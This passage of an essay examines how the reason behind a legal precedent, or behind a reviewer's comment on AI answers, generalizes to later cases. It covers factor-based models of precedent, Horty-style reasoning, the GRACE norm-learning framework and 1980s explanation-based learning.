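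The Supreme Court's 2025 decision established that the principle applied to Andrew's case but left open whether it was enough to overturn the result. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the Oklahoma court had applied the principle reasonably. A panel of the appeals court ruled against her, and the full court declined to rehear the case on August 14, 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Brenda Andrew*. She has since petitioned the Supreme Court again.

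### Rules written from one vivid case

The first park court had trouble with wheelchairs partly because its judges hadn't thought of them. In "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006), Schauer argued that deciding a real dispute makes judges more likely to overlook such cases. Sherwin sets out Schauer's argument and replies to it in *Judges as Rulemakers*.

Schauer thought that a concrete case often distorts a judge's view of the other cases her rule will cover, though many lawyers believe it helps her write a good rule. Facts that come easily to mind seem more typical than they are, and the way the parties frame the dispute can hide other concerns. The judge also wants to do justice to the people in front of her. If the driver in the park had run over a child, "no vehicles" would have seemed an obviously good rule, and neither side would have had much reason to mention wheelchairs.

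A vivid case can also persuade a judge to abandon a good rule. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time still gives some bad results, and the people harmed by them are especially likely to go to court. A judge who sees only their cases may conclude that the rule is faulty. But a bad rule can last for years without a court reconsidering it, because people whose cases clearly fall under a rule tend to settle.

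Sherwin accepts much of this but argues that traditional legal methods offer some protection. A judge who studies precedents and looks for analogies has to consider the facts of other disputes, which gives her a broader view of what a rule might do. Sherwin and Schauer both favor narrow rulings at first, with firm rules only after courts have seen a range of cases. Sherwin acknowledges that neither of them has data. Schauer's point about settlements also weakens her remedy, because past cases are a larger sample than one case but still overrepresent the disputes that people thought worth litigating.

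*Andrew* may be an example of the problem. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Fourteenth Amendment — Due Process — Habeas Corpus — Andrew v. White* (2025), argues that the Supreme Court stretched its earlier law, perhaps because the prosecution's conduct was strikingly misogynistic. For instance, most of the closest precedents concerned sentencing, while most of the evidence Andrew challenged came from the earlier stage of her trial. But some older cases had applied the same principle at that stage, and we can't know whether the justices would have ruled differently on less striking facts.

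### Rulings confined to their own facts

A court worried about setting too broad a rule can try to avoid setting any rule for later cases. *Bush v. Gore* (2000) is the best-known example. After a very close presidential election in Florida, the state's highest court ordered a recount by hand, and officials in different counties used different standards to judge unclear ballots. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and ended the recount. Many American counties used different voting machines and counting methods, so the same reason could have cast doubt on elections nationwide. The majority wrote that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances", because equal protection in elections raises many complexities.

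In Bush v. Gore, the Court limited its equal protection reasoning to "the present circumstances", and critics saw this as a reason the Court was unwilling to apply to anyone else. If Schauer is right that giving a reason creates a presumptive commitment, a court that wants to limit its reason has to say what makes later cases different, not just announce that there is no commitment. The majority did distinguish counties choosing their own voting systems from a single court ordering a statewide recount without imposing a uniform standard, though it had the power to impose one. A later judge can apply that distinction to a new election, but "the present circumstances" doesn't help her decide whether the reason applies, since every case has its own circumstances.

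The justices had a better excuse for caution, because they ruled one day after hearing argument and had little time to think about other elections. A narrow ruling arguably followed Schauer's advice, but a court can rule narrowly and still name the facts that mattered.

### Why courts limit dicta, and whether others should

Some of the reasons for giving dicta less weight apply only to courts. American federal courts can decide only actual disputes, and a judge who sets rules on matters outside the dispute may be taking over a legislature's work. That concern doesn't apply to a reviewer of AI answers, whose employer may want her to write general rules.

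Courts also depend on argument between opponents. The driver had good reason to attack the rule against cars, but no wheelchair user was there to attack the broader rule against vehicles. The losing party can also appeal the decision, but few people will pay to appeal an aside. The drug-dose reviewer had no opponent even on the pair of answers she judged, so her comment hasn't survived opposing argument, as a court's holding usually has.

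Another reason applies to any learner. In *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821), Chief Justice John Marshall explained why the Supreme Court would not follow some broad language in one of its earlier opinions. He wrote that a court carefully investigates the question before it, but seldom works out fully how its other statements bear on other cases. The same is probably true of the reviewer, who may never have thought about arithmetic. If she had added that computer code should always include comments, a learner would have even less reason to rely on that remark, since she had no code in front of her.

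This argument depends on what the speaker was attending to, so it weakens if the speaker considered other cases. If a reviewer wrote "say what you are unsure of" after reading fifty varied questions, the comment would deserve a broader reading than if she had read only one. The necessity test misses this difference because it depends only on what the outcome required. The Ninth Circuit's definition comes closer to capturing it, as does a rule reported by the Michigan Courts, under which a statement is not a dictum if the court intentionally decided an issue relevant to the case. Judges applying either rule can look in the opinion for signs that the earlier court thought the issue through. A one-line comment seldom contains such signs, so a reviewer who wants a learner to apply her reason widely would do well to note which other questions she had in mind.

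## Formal models of what a precedent's reason settles

Even a one-line comment settles some later cases, and legal theorists and logicians have built models that determine exactly which ones. They designed the models for courts, but the models require only past decisions and the reasons given for them, so they can also be applied to the drug-dose reviewer.

The models describe a case by its *factors*, which are facts that each count for one outcome or the other. Suppose an airline refuses to carry a passenger's animal and the passenger sues for discrimination. The animal's being on a leash counts for the passenger, and its being a safety risk counts for the airline. There are three main views of what a later court must respect in an earlier ruling on such a dispute.

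On the *rule model*, the first court's reason becomes a rule. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend a strict version, in which the rule controls every later case it covers unless a court with the power to do so overrules it. If the first court ruled for the airline because the animal was a safety risk, airlines may refuse any animal that is a safety risk. This makes later rulings predictable, but it does not let courts distinguish precedents, which they do all the time.

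Under the *result model*, the stated reason plays no role. A later court must follow the earlier decision only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning, as in "if a fifteen-year-old is too young to buy a knife, so is a fourteen-year-old." The model is close to Goodhart's view that the material facts and the outcome are what bind.

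Grant Lamond proposed a version of the *reason model* in 2005, and John Horty formalized it in 2011. Horty's book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) develops it. On this model, a court's reason shows which considerations outweighed which others in the case before it. Later courts must respect that ranking, but may reach a different outcome if the new case contains an opposing consideration the first court did not have to weigh.

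| Model | An earlier decision controls a new case if |
|---|---|
| Rule model (strict) | the new case has every factor in the stated reason |
| Reason model | the new case has every factor in the stated reason, and no opposing factor that the earlier case lacked |
| Result model | the new case has every factor that favored the earlier outcome, cited or not, and no opposing factor that the earlier case lacked |

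The conditions get stricter down the table, so the same precedent controls the most cases under the rule model and the fewest under the result model. If the reason model is correct, a learner who follows the rule model will overgeneralize, and one who follows the result model will undergeneralize.

### How one decision ranks reasons

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a version of the reason model that largely follows Horty's. A case has three parts:

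- X, the fact situation, which contains all the factors present on either side
- R, the reason the court cited, which contains one or more of the factors in X that favor the winner
- s, the outcome

The court thought R was enough to justify the outcome despite everything on the other side. R therefore outranks every opposing factor in X, and every combination of them. A reason that contains all of R and some further factors for the same side is at least as strong as R, so it outranks them too. If U < V means that V outranks U, then the case gives us:

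U < V whenever U ⊆ X_opp and R ⊆ V

Here X_opp is the set of factors in X that favored the loser, V is any set of factors favoring the winner, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Factors that favored the winner but were not cited by the court do not affect the ranking.

A later court combines the rankings from all the past cases. The record is *inconsistent* if it ranks V above U and also U above V. If the record is consistent, a new decision is *permissible* when adding it and its reason keeps the record consistent. A court must rule for one side if no available reason would make a decision for the other side permissible.

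The condition for the reason model in the table follows from these definitions. Suppose a new case contains R, and the court wants to rule for the side that lost the earlier case. If the only factors on that side were also present in the earlier case, the record already ranks them below R, so the new ruling would contradict it by ranking them above R. But if the court can cite at least one factor for that side that the earlier case lacked, the earlier ranking does not cover the court's reason, and the ruling does not contradict that precedent.

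### The crocodile and the assistance dog

In Mullins's main example, a passenger wanted to bring his pet crocodile on a flight. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which counted for the passenger, but it was a safety or hygiene risk, which counted for the airline. The court ruled for the airline because of the risk. This gives one ranking:

{leash or cage} < {risk}

A second passenger then wants to bring a dog. The dog is also restrained and also a risk, but it is the passenger's assistance animal, a factor in the passenger's favor that was absent from the crocodile case. The second court could consider three rulings:

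1. It may rule for the airline because of the risk. The record would then also rank the risk above the dog's role as an assistance animal.
2. It may not rule for the passenger because the dog is restrained. That would rank {risk} < {leash or cage}, the reverse of the first court's ranking.
3. It may rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal. That would rank {risk} < {assistance animal}, and the first court never compared those two.

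Suppose the second court chooses the third ruling. A third passenger then arrives with an assistance dog that poses a risk and is neither leashed nor caged. On the reason model, the third court must rule for the passenger, because the second court treated an assistance dog's role as enough to outweigh the risk. On the result model, the third court may rule either way. The second dog was restrained and this one is not, so this passenger's case is weaker than the one that won.

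The third court would also be free under the reason model if the second court had cited both the restraint and the dog's role. A reason with fewer factors binds more widely, because more cases contain all of them. A court that lists every factor in the winner's favor therefore leaves later courts more freedom, even though its justification may seem stronger.

### The drug-dose comment as a precedent

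The reviewer's preference for answer A can be described in the same way. Two factors favor answer A, which admits uncertainty and gives a range. Answer B has a long explanation, so let "longer" be a factor in its favor. The reviewer cited only the admission of uncertainty, which gives:

{longer} < {admits uncertainty}

Suppose one of two answers about the population of the Bronze Age town admits uncertainty without giving a range, and the other is longer. If no other factor is present, a learner using the reason model must prefer the first answer. If the reviewer had written "because it says what it is unsure of and gives a range", the learner could choose either.

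Suppose instead that a user asks for a one-word answer. One reply is a single word, and the other adds a sentence of doubt. The user's request favors the first reply, but it wasn't a factor in the drug-dose pair, so the reviewer can prefer either reply without contradicting her first comment. If she prefers the one-word reply because of the request, the request will outrank an admission of uncertainty in later cases, and the ranking will be reversed if she prefers the other reply because it admits uncertainty.

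Schauer's presumption works similarly, but the reason model specifies what can rebut it. A learner who dislikes the reviewer's comment cannot set it aside merely because the other answer is longer, since the reviewer's reason already outweighed length in the earlier case. She needs an opposing factor that was absent from that case.

Avoiding a precedent may still be too easy, because the formal model lets a court rely on any new opposing factor, however weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this problem with an example from trust law. A trustee wrongfully gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient to return it, even though she received it in good faith. A later court that thinks this decision was a mistake could try to avoid the precedent by pointing out that the new case involves land and the earlier one did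 not.

In the encyclopedia's defense of Lamond's account, the later court must treat the earlier decision as correct and ask whether the difference makes a better case against returning the property than the original facts did. The property being land may not affect who should have it. But if the recipient had already used the property as security for a loan, a court might reasonably let her keep it. This test requires judges to compare the strength of reasons across cases, which Alexander has argued they generally cannot do. A learner applying the reviewer's comment would face the same difficulty, since the record ranks only the factors that somebody has already compared.

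### Choosing the factors

The model can also give a bad answer when the list omits an important factor. For example, the reply "56, though I am not certain" admits uncertainty and is longer than the reply "56". Those are the only two listed factors that could apply here, and both favor the hedged reply, so the learner must prefer it.

There are at least two ways to fix this. One is to add "there is nothing to be unsure about" as a factor in favor of the plain reply, which would leave the learner free to prefer it. Another is to replace "admits uncertainty" with "admits uncertainty where the evidence is weak", so that the reviewer's comment would have no bearing on arithmetic. Either change narrows the scope of the comment, but the reason model cannot determine which change to make, or whether the reviewer would accept it. Whoever writes the list of factors therefore makes much of the choice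 between the four scopes.

Courts similarly choose whether to describe the driver in the park as having a car or a vehicle, and the reason model takes their description as given.

Whoever writes the list must also state which side each factor favors. If the reviewer sees brevity as a merit, length should not count for answer B. B would then have no factor on its side, and her decision would not show that an admission of uncertainty outweighs anything. Each factor favors the same side in every case, although its rank can depend on which other factors are present. A holist would object that some considerations favor different sides in different cases. The writer could answer this with more specific factors, such as "longer, where the user wants detail", but would first have to know when length helps.

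Mullins points out other simplifications in the basic model. It moves straight from factors to an outcome, whereas judges often reason through intermediate steps. It also treats factors as either present or absent, but the evidence about a drug dose, for example, can be weak to varying degrees, and a reviewer might tolerate a confident answer when the evidence is only slightly weak.

Even a good list won't help much if the decisions conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which the plaintiff won one case and the defendant won a second, even though the defendant's position was weaker in the second. Precedent then requires a third court to rule for both sides. Reviewers with different tastes could easily produce such a record. The definition above of a permissible decision assumes a consistent record, so a learner couldn't use it until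 someone resolved the conflict or extended the model.

### Adding facts to an earlier reason

Suppose the court deciding the case of the unleashed assistance dog wants to rule for the airline. The assistance dog in the earlier case was restrained, so the court announces that the earlier ruling depended on the restraint as well as on the dog being an assistance animal. The court has replaced the reason {assistance animal} with {leash or cage, assistance animal}, which does not apply to the new case because the dog is unrestrained.

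Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. It looks a lot like distinguishing, in which a court relies on something in the new case that was absent from the old one. In a restrictive reinterpretation, the court instead relies on something in the old case that the earlier court did not cite and that is absent from the new one.

Real courts narrow the reach of earlier decisions. English law once had a doctrine of common employment, under which an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. Mullins describes how the House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

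A court that reinterprets a precedent must keep the earlier outcome, and it can add to the reason only facts that were present in the earlier case and favored the winner. For example, it cannot reinterpret the crocodile ruling as depending partly on the passenger's failure to give advance notice if he did give notice. But a court can reinterpret more than one precedent. Suppose another ruling favored a passenger who had bought a separate ticket for an assistance animal, and the court in that case also cited only the animal's role. A court that wants to rule against the passenger with the unleashed dog can add the restraint to the reason in the crocodile ruling and the ticket to the reason in the other. Neither precedent then controls the new case.

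If courts do this to every precedent, each reason will eventually include every factor that favored the winner. The reason model's condition in the table then becomes the same as the result model's. Mullins's collapse result proves that the two models then require the same outcomes, so the reasons courts originally stated make no difference to which outcomes later courts must reach. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model in which every court cites all the factors in the winner's favor.

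A learner could treat the drug-dose comment the same way. If an answer about the Bronze Age town admits uncertainty but doesn't give a range, the learner could claim that the reviewer really preferred answer A because it did both. Her comment mentions only one of these features, but a learner that can reinterpret the comment without limit can ignore that.

Treating the absence of a leash or cage as a new factor in the airline's favor might be simpler, since the court could then distinguish the precedent in the ordinary way. This is plausible for dogs, but Mullins doubts that it works in general. If nobody recorded whether an animal was restrained, a court would have to decide whether to assume that it wasn't. The absence of a factor can also be neutral. A defendant in a trade secrets dispute gains nothing from having bribed nobody, even though bribing the plaintiff's employee would count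 for the plaintiff. Mullins also cites Gabriel Broughton's 2025 result that one very plausible way of adding negative factors makes the reason model collapse into the result model as well.

### Can the stated reason still constrain anyone?

Horty regards restrictive reinterpretation as a disguised form of overruling, and Mullins largely agrees. When the second court distinguished the crocodile case, it left the first court's ranking in place and added a new one. When the third court reinterprets the ruling on the assistance dog, it removes a ranking, because the record no longer shows that an assistance animal's role alone outweighs the risk. But some of the precedent survives, since the role and the restraint together still outweigh the risk. Mullins therefore calls the practice "constrained overruling".

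He thinks there are good reasons to allow the practice only in courts that can also overrule precedents, because it removes something an earlier court decided. Lower courts would still have to follow the stated reason or distinguish the case. The collapse would then mainly be a problem for models of the highest courts.

To limit those courts, Mullins also suggests that a court reinterpreting one precedent might have to make the same change to every related case. In his simple version, two cases are related if the courts cited the same reason for the same outcome and the cases share at least one opposing factor. The two rulings for passengers with assistance animals are related, because both courts cited the animal's role and both animals were a risk. The third court could not add the restraint to the reason in both rulings, because the restraint was not a factor in the case with the separate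 ticket. Each time a court relies on the same reason in a different situation, a later court may have fewer facts that it can add to that reason.

But Mullins is inclined to treat this as an informal limit. A court that reinterprets one ruling and leaves the other alone may look "opportunistic or unprincipled", but it has not broken a formal rule of precedent. This is a large concession, because the stated reason no longer strictly limits what a high court may decide. On the reason model, the court still has to explain why the stated reasons do not apply. It could ignore both rulings without comment on the result model, because the new case is weaker for the passenger than either of them.

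The idea of related cases would also help a learner interpret the reviewer's comments. If she gives the same reason for preferring an answer without a range to the question about the Bronze Age town, it becomes much harder to claim that the range was essential to her first judgment. Ten more comments on children's drug doses would not rule out that claim if they were all about answers that give ranges.

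### Whether this is the rule model again

McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account is "extensionally equivalent" to an older one by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, meaning that the two give the same verdict in every case. Raz thought that precedents create rules that later courts may narrow. McBride adds that Lamond relies on several contestable assumptions that Raz does not need.

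The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions for narrowing a rule. The new rule must keep all the factors in the old one, and it must still support the result of the earlier case. The crocodile ruling might create the rule that an airline may refuse an animal that is a safety risk. The second court can add "unless it is an assistance animal", because the airline would still win the crocodile case, but it cannot add "unless it is on a leash or in a cage", because the airline would then lose that case. The reason model gave the same results.

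Equivalence is a problem for someone who claims that the reasons account permits different decisions, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty himself proved that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. He argued that courts are best thought of as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, rather than creating and modifying rules. This view makes better sense of what lower courts do. On Raz's account, a lower court can rewrite a higher court's rule even though it cannot overrule the higher court, whereas on the reason model it adds to the higher court's ranking without changing it.

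Raz's and Horty's accounts differ on the unleashed assistance dog. A court could narrow "assistance animals may fly" to "assistance animals may fly if they are on a leash or in a cage". This satisfies both conditions, because the earlier assistance dog was restrained and its owner would still win. Horty would call this overruling. Lamond accepts it as a common way of distinguishing, which brings him closer to Raz. A learner therefore needs to know whether she may add uncited facts to an earlier reason. This affects her decisions more than whether she calls the reason a rule.

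### Artificial agents that learn from decided cases

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty applied this approach to machines in "Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning" (2022). They give a formal method by which a machine could build up norms from the decisions people make in particular cases and the reasons they give, much as courts build up the common law. Developers would not have to write down a complete set of norms in advance.

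*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, GRACE, which surrounds an existing AI agent with two parts, a Moral Module and a Guard. The Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible, the agent chooses an action of one of those kinds, and the Guard blocks the action if it does not comply. A Moral Advisor, who could be a person or a committee, objects when the agent does something wrong, and says what it should have done and why.

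The Moral Module stores reasons as *default rules*, an approach taken from Horty's earlier work. A default rule has the form "if P, then normally do Q", and a higher-ranked default overrides it when the two conflict. The crocodile ruling could supply the default "if the animal is a safety risk, rule for the airline". The ruling on the assistance dog would then supply a higher-ranked default in favor of the passenger.

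Jahn and colleagues illustrate the system with a hypothetical therapy assistant:

1. The assistant starts with two defaults. It should protect sensitive data, and it should follow a patient's explicit wishes. The second outranks the first.
2. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive data, so the first default applies. The assistant cannot alert anyone effectively without revealing where he is, and it does nothing.
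3. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds the default "if harm is foreseeable, report it". It ranks this above every default that applied in the case, which here means only the one about sensitive data.
4. The assistant later receives a similar message in which the patient also asks it not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with his explicit wish, and nobody has ranked those two defaults. The Moral Module therefore permits either action and leaves the choice to the underlying agent.

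In the example, the assistant chooses to call for help, and the Guard checks that it is calling an emergency number. But the Moral Module would also have allowed it to respect the patient's wish and do nothing. This is consistent with the reason model, because the wish is an opposing factor that was absent from the first case. It is also probably undergeneralization, because an advisor who wanted the first risk reported would be unlikely to expect the assistant to stay silent when a patient asks it to. Unlike a court, which can take its time over a question that precedent leaves open, the assistant may have to act at once. Developers could make it ask the advisor about such conflicts, or give it a safe action to take until someone answers.

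The new default could also apply too broadly, because it covers foreseeable harm regardless of how serious the harm is. If a patient says he is going running on a sore knee, and the module classes this as foreseeable harm, the default would favor reporting it over protecting his privacy. The advisor could correct this by adding another reason, but only after noticing the mistake.

The therapy assistant is an illustration and does not show how often such mistakes would occur. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for agents trained by reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces the agent's performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, and how well the system uses advice from real people.

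People still have to write the initial defaults and decide what kinds of fact they mention, such as "sensitive data", and the advisor has to identify the right reason when something goes wrong. WWTF, a Viennese research funder, describes a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to automate part of this work by translating large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use. But a system like GRACE also has to recognize the relevant facts in each new case. If a patient writes only that nobody will have to worry about him after tonight, the default about foreseeable harm will not help unless the system recognizes the message as a warning.

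## Explanation-based learning and generalization by proof

Recognizing that message as a warning takes a lot of unstated knowledge. In the 1980s, several AI researchers wrote programs that used background knowledge to generalize from a single example. Most learning programs of the time compared many examples to find shared features. The new programs proved why one example deserved its label and kept only the features used in the proof. This became known as *explanation-based learning*.

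Two accounts of explanation-based learning appeared in the same journal in 1986. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave one procedure that covered several earlier programs. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, replied with six criticisms and a procedure of their own.

### From one example to a rule

Mitchell and colleagues' procedure needs four inputs. Their main example is a learner that must work out when it is safe to stack one object on another.

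- The *goal concept* defines what the learner should come to recognize. It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- The *training example* is one case that fits the concept. A red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 is on a blue end table. The description also names the owners.
- The *domain theory* is the background knowledge from which the learner can prove that the example fits. Here it includes the rules that weight is volume times density, that an object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and that an end table weighs 5 by default.
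- The *operationality criterion* specifies which terms the learned rule may use. They must be easy for the learner to check, like volume, color or whether one number is less than another. Without this criterion, the goal concept would already be an acceptable answer and there would be nothing to learn.

The learner then takes four steps:

1. Build the proof. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the end table weighs 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter, so the stack is safe.
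2. Drop the facts that the proof did not use. These are the colors, the owners, and the fact that the upper object is a box.
3. Replace constants with variables as far as the proof allows. The learner works backward from the conclusion and finds what each step requires. The box could have any volume v and density d, provided that v × d is less than 5. The end table has to stay, because the figure of 5 came from a rule about end tables.
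4. State the rule.

In this example, the result is:

If x has volume v and density d, v × d < 5, and y is an end table, then it is safe to stack x on y.

The third step must do more than replace constants with variables, as some earlier programs had done. If the learner did only that to the box's volume and density, the rule would allow a box with a volume of 10 and a density of 1, which weighs twice as much as the table. The limit on v × d prevents this, and the learner gets it directly from the proof. A program that looked for patterns across many examples would have to consider a huge number of simpler features first, such as whether the two owners are of different sexes.

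DeJong and Mooney found that the conclusion sometimes needs narrowing too. In their example, a program proves from a few facts that a depressed man who has bought a gun will kill himself. The 1986 procedure finds the right conditions but leaves the conclusion as "x kills y", so the learned rule would predict that anyone at all will kill a depressed person who buys a gun. Their own procedure keeps the requirement that x and y be the same person.

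### How far a proof reaches

In this approach, a reason extends as far as the proof behind it, so the learned rule covers exactly the cases in which the same proof would work. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, describes a result by the computer scientist Steven Minton that makes this precise. Among the rules that are correct according to the domain theory and keep the structure of the original proof, there is a most inclusive one, and Minton's version of the method finds it.

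This rule is usually narrower than the goal concept. A heavy crate on a sturdy end table is safe because the table is not fragile, but the proof about the red box relied on weight. The learner would need another example to cover the crate.

We can apply the method to the drug-dose reviewer by giving the learner a small domain theory:

- Other things being equal, an answer is better if it helps the user judge how far to rely on it.
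- When the evidence is weak, admitting doubt helps the user do that.
- If few trials exist on a question, the evidence is weak.

The proof that answer A is better uses only the facts that few trials exist and that answer A admits doubt. The learned rule therefore leaves out the child, the kidneys and the length of the answers. The rule is that, other things being equal, admitting doubt makes an answer better if few trials exist on the question. It applies to a question about a little-studied migraine treatment but not to one about 7 times 8.

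The rule doesn't apply to the Bronze Age town either, since nobody runs trials on ancient populations. But if the learner can check directly whether evidence is weak, it can end the proof one step earlier, at "the evidence is weak", and the rule will cover the town. The operationality criterion therefore determines here whether the reviewer's reason extends beyond medicine.

Somebody has to choose the list of factors before the reason model of precedent can settle anything. In explanation-based learning, the proof determines which facts are relevant, but somebody still has to write the domain theory. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that how far the method generalizes depends strongly on how general that theory's rules are.

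### When the domain theory is wrong

A default assumption can make a learned rule too broad. The domain theory assumes by default that an end table weighs 5, so the learned rule allows a box weighing less than 5 to be stacked on one. It would therefore allow a box weighing 3 on a dollhouse end table that weighs 1. The rule contains only the number, so a learner using it cannot tell that 5 was only a default. Mitchell and colleagues note a related problem. A learner that knows an end table's volume and density may calculate a weight other than 5, and the theory then gives two weights for one table.

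A theory about the reviewer could have the same flaw. If it assumed by default that admissions of doubt are sincere, the learned rule would reward a stock disclaimer.

Sometimes the parts of the theory are each reasonable but fail in combination. Patrick Winston and colleagues wrote a program called ANALOGY that learned to recognize cups. It treated a cup as a stable, open vessel that a person can lift, and its rule that a handle makes an object liftable came from suitcases. DeJong and Mooney point out that this program would accept a cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail, even though a hand holding that handle would get in the way of drinking.

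Adding "a person can drink from it" to the definition would not be enough. The pail is easy to lift, and it would be easy to drink from if nobody had to hold the handle, but doing both at once is a problem. A program could check every possible interaction like this, but DeJong and Mooney think that would be too slow to be practical. They suggest using a rough theory until it fails, then going back through the proof to find the steps responsible and narrowing the rule there. They knew of only one possible example of a program that did this. Mooney's group later worked on repairing domain theories, and the UT Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Publications* page traces that work to this early research.

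A theory can also be too weak to prove anything. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a stock that doubled in a year. A learner can use economics to infer that the company's cash on hand may have mattered and that the president's middle initial probably did not, but it cannot prove why the price doubled. In chess the theory is complete, because the rules determine whether any opening move leads to a win, but the proof would be too long to construct. Mitchell and colleagues concede that for most real-world tasks it is unrealistic to expect a learner to start with a strong enough theory. A learner with a weak theory can still use it to decide which features to consider, but the resulting rule is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

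### Rules that rarely apply

Even when the theory is true, a learned rule can keep incidental details of the example it came from. Suppose the learner from the stacking example is given a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, and then an ashtray of unknown density. Its theory implies that the ashtray is lighter than an end table. But the first proof calculated the box's weight from its volume and density, so the learned rule requires both and does not apply to the ashtray.

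DeJong and Mooney give another example, from a program that reads stories. In one story, a man kidnaps a millionaire's daughter and telephones her father to demand a ransom. The call is part of the explanation of how the kidnapper got the money, because the father had to know the terms. Under Mitchell and colleagues' procedure, as they read it, the program would therefore learn that a kidnapping requires a telephone call, and would not recognize one in which the kidnapper sent a ransom note instead.

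DeJong and Mooney avoid this by using general concepts that the program already has. The program represents telephoning as one way of communicating, and the rest of the explanation depends only on the communication, so it removes the telephone. Similarly, it replaces "the victim's father" with "someone who has a close relationship with the victim". It had already dropped the detail that the victim wore blue jeans, because nothing in the explanation depended on it.

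The kidnapping example also shows why DeJong and Mooney object to a fixed operationality criterion. How easy a term is to check depends on the case and on what the learner already knows. In 1986, "provable" was easy to check for "2 + 2 = 4" but not for Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved. They would let the learner treat any goal as operational once it has a general method for achieving that goal, so the set of usable terms grows as it learns.

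This solution partly helps with the reviewer's comment. A learner whose first proof depended on the number of trials could replace "few trials exist" with "the evidence is weak" if it already had a general concept of weak evidence and a way to recognize it. A learner that knew only about trials would have to keep the narrower rule.

### The utility problem

A learned rule can be correct and still not be worth keeping. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, studied rules that tell a problem-solving program which step to try next. The program has to check whether each rule applies, and these checks take time. If they take more time than the rules save, learning makes the program slower. This is the *utility problem*. A set of lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, *Explanation-Based Learning*, gives Minton's measure of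 a rule's value:

Utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds whenever it applies, applies once in every 20 checks, and takes 4 milliseconds to check. Its utility is 50 × 0.05 − 4, so the program loses an average of 1.5 milliseconds per check. A narrow rule is especially likely to have this problem because the program checks it often but seldom uses it. But a broad rule can also slow a program down if it keeps the program from using a more efficient rule for a special case.

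*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* separates two sources of the slowdown. Some individual rules take a very long time to check. A program can also accumulate so many rules that checking them all is slow, even if each one is quick to check.

Minton tested his solution in a system called PRODIGY, which discarded any rule that it estimated took more time to use than it saved. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs two to three times faster. Rules written by hand gave a similar improvement. But Zito-Wolf points out that these were simple artificial settings and that PRODIGY needed extra knowledge about each one to simplify its rules.

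The results also depended on the kind of explanation. PRODIGY learned its best rules from simple problems, while long and complicated ones tended to give rules that were too specific. Oren Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) showed that the system relied on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same kind of step. A proof that a robot can clear a stack of three blocks by removing them one at a time from the top does repeat a step, once for each block. A rule that keeps the proof's structure therefore covers stacks of three but not stacks of four, although a person would see at once that the height doesn't matter.

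PRODIGY measures a rule's utility by its effect on speed, which doesn't show whether a reviewer would accept the rule. A rule about an unusual kind of question might almost never apply but still prevent a serious mistake when it did. Anyone using the same approach for reviewers' comments would have to count the harm from wrong answers as well as the time spent checking.

### Does the learner learn anything new?

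The stacking learner could have proved that a light box is safe on an end table before it learned the rule, because the rule follows from its domain theory. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, asked what such a learner gains. He used AI researcher Allen Newell's proposal to describe a system by its goals and knowledge, ignoring how it computes. Described this way, a system knows everything that follows logically from its knowledge. So if a program could already solve certain calculus problems given unlimited time, learning which step to try in them adds nothing to its knowledge. Dietterich called this *symbol-level learning*, because only the program's internal workings improve.

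Mitchell and colleagues accept that their method only brings out what the learner implicitly knows, but they consider this description somewhat misleading. Someone who has just heard the rules of chess implicitly knows the best strategy but still has more to learn. Dietterich also found it unsatisfying to conclude that grandmasters gain no knowledge from years of study. He suggested treating a grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search every possible game. The other stores patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and this second system does gain knowledge.

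Dietterich contrasted these learners with MRS, a database program. MRS stores the rule that all men are mortal, so when a user tells it that Homer is a man, it can infer that Homer is mortal. This is new knowledge because it depends on a fact from outside the program.

If the learner's theory already implies that admitting doubt made answer A better, a reviewer's comment saying so only tells the learner which proof to use. That is still useful if answer A is better in several ways. If the theory says nothing about doubt, the comment supplies a missing premise, as the user did for MRS. The learner then has to decide how general that premise is, and explanation-based learning cannot settle that.

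Programs that generalize without a domain theory must make a similar choice. Dietterich describes one that is given three objects. A small red square and a big black circle are pretty, and a small black circle is not. The program prefers short, general rules, but "red or big things are pretty" and "square or big things are pretty" fit that preference equally well, and the examples do not justify choosing one over the other.

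### A comment as part of a proof

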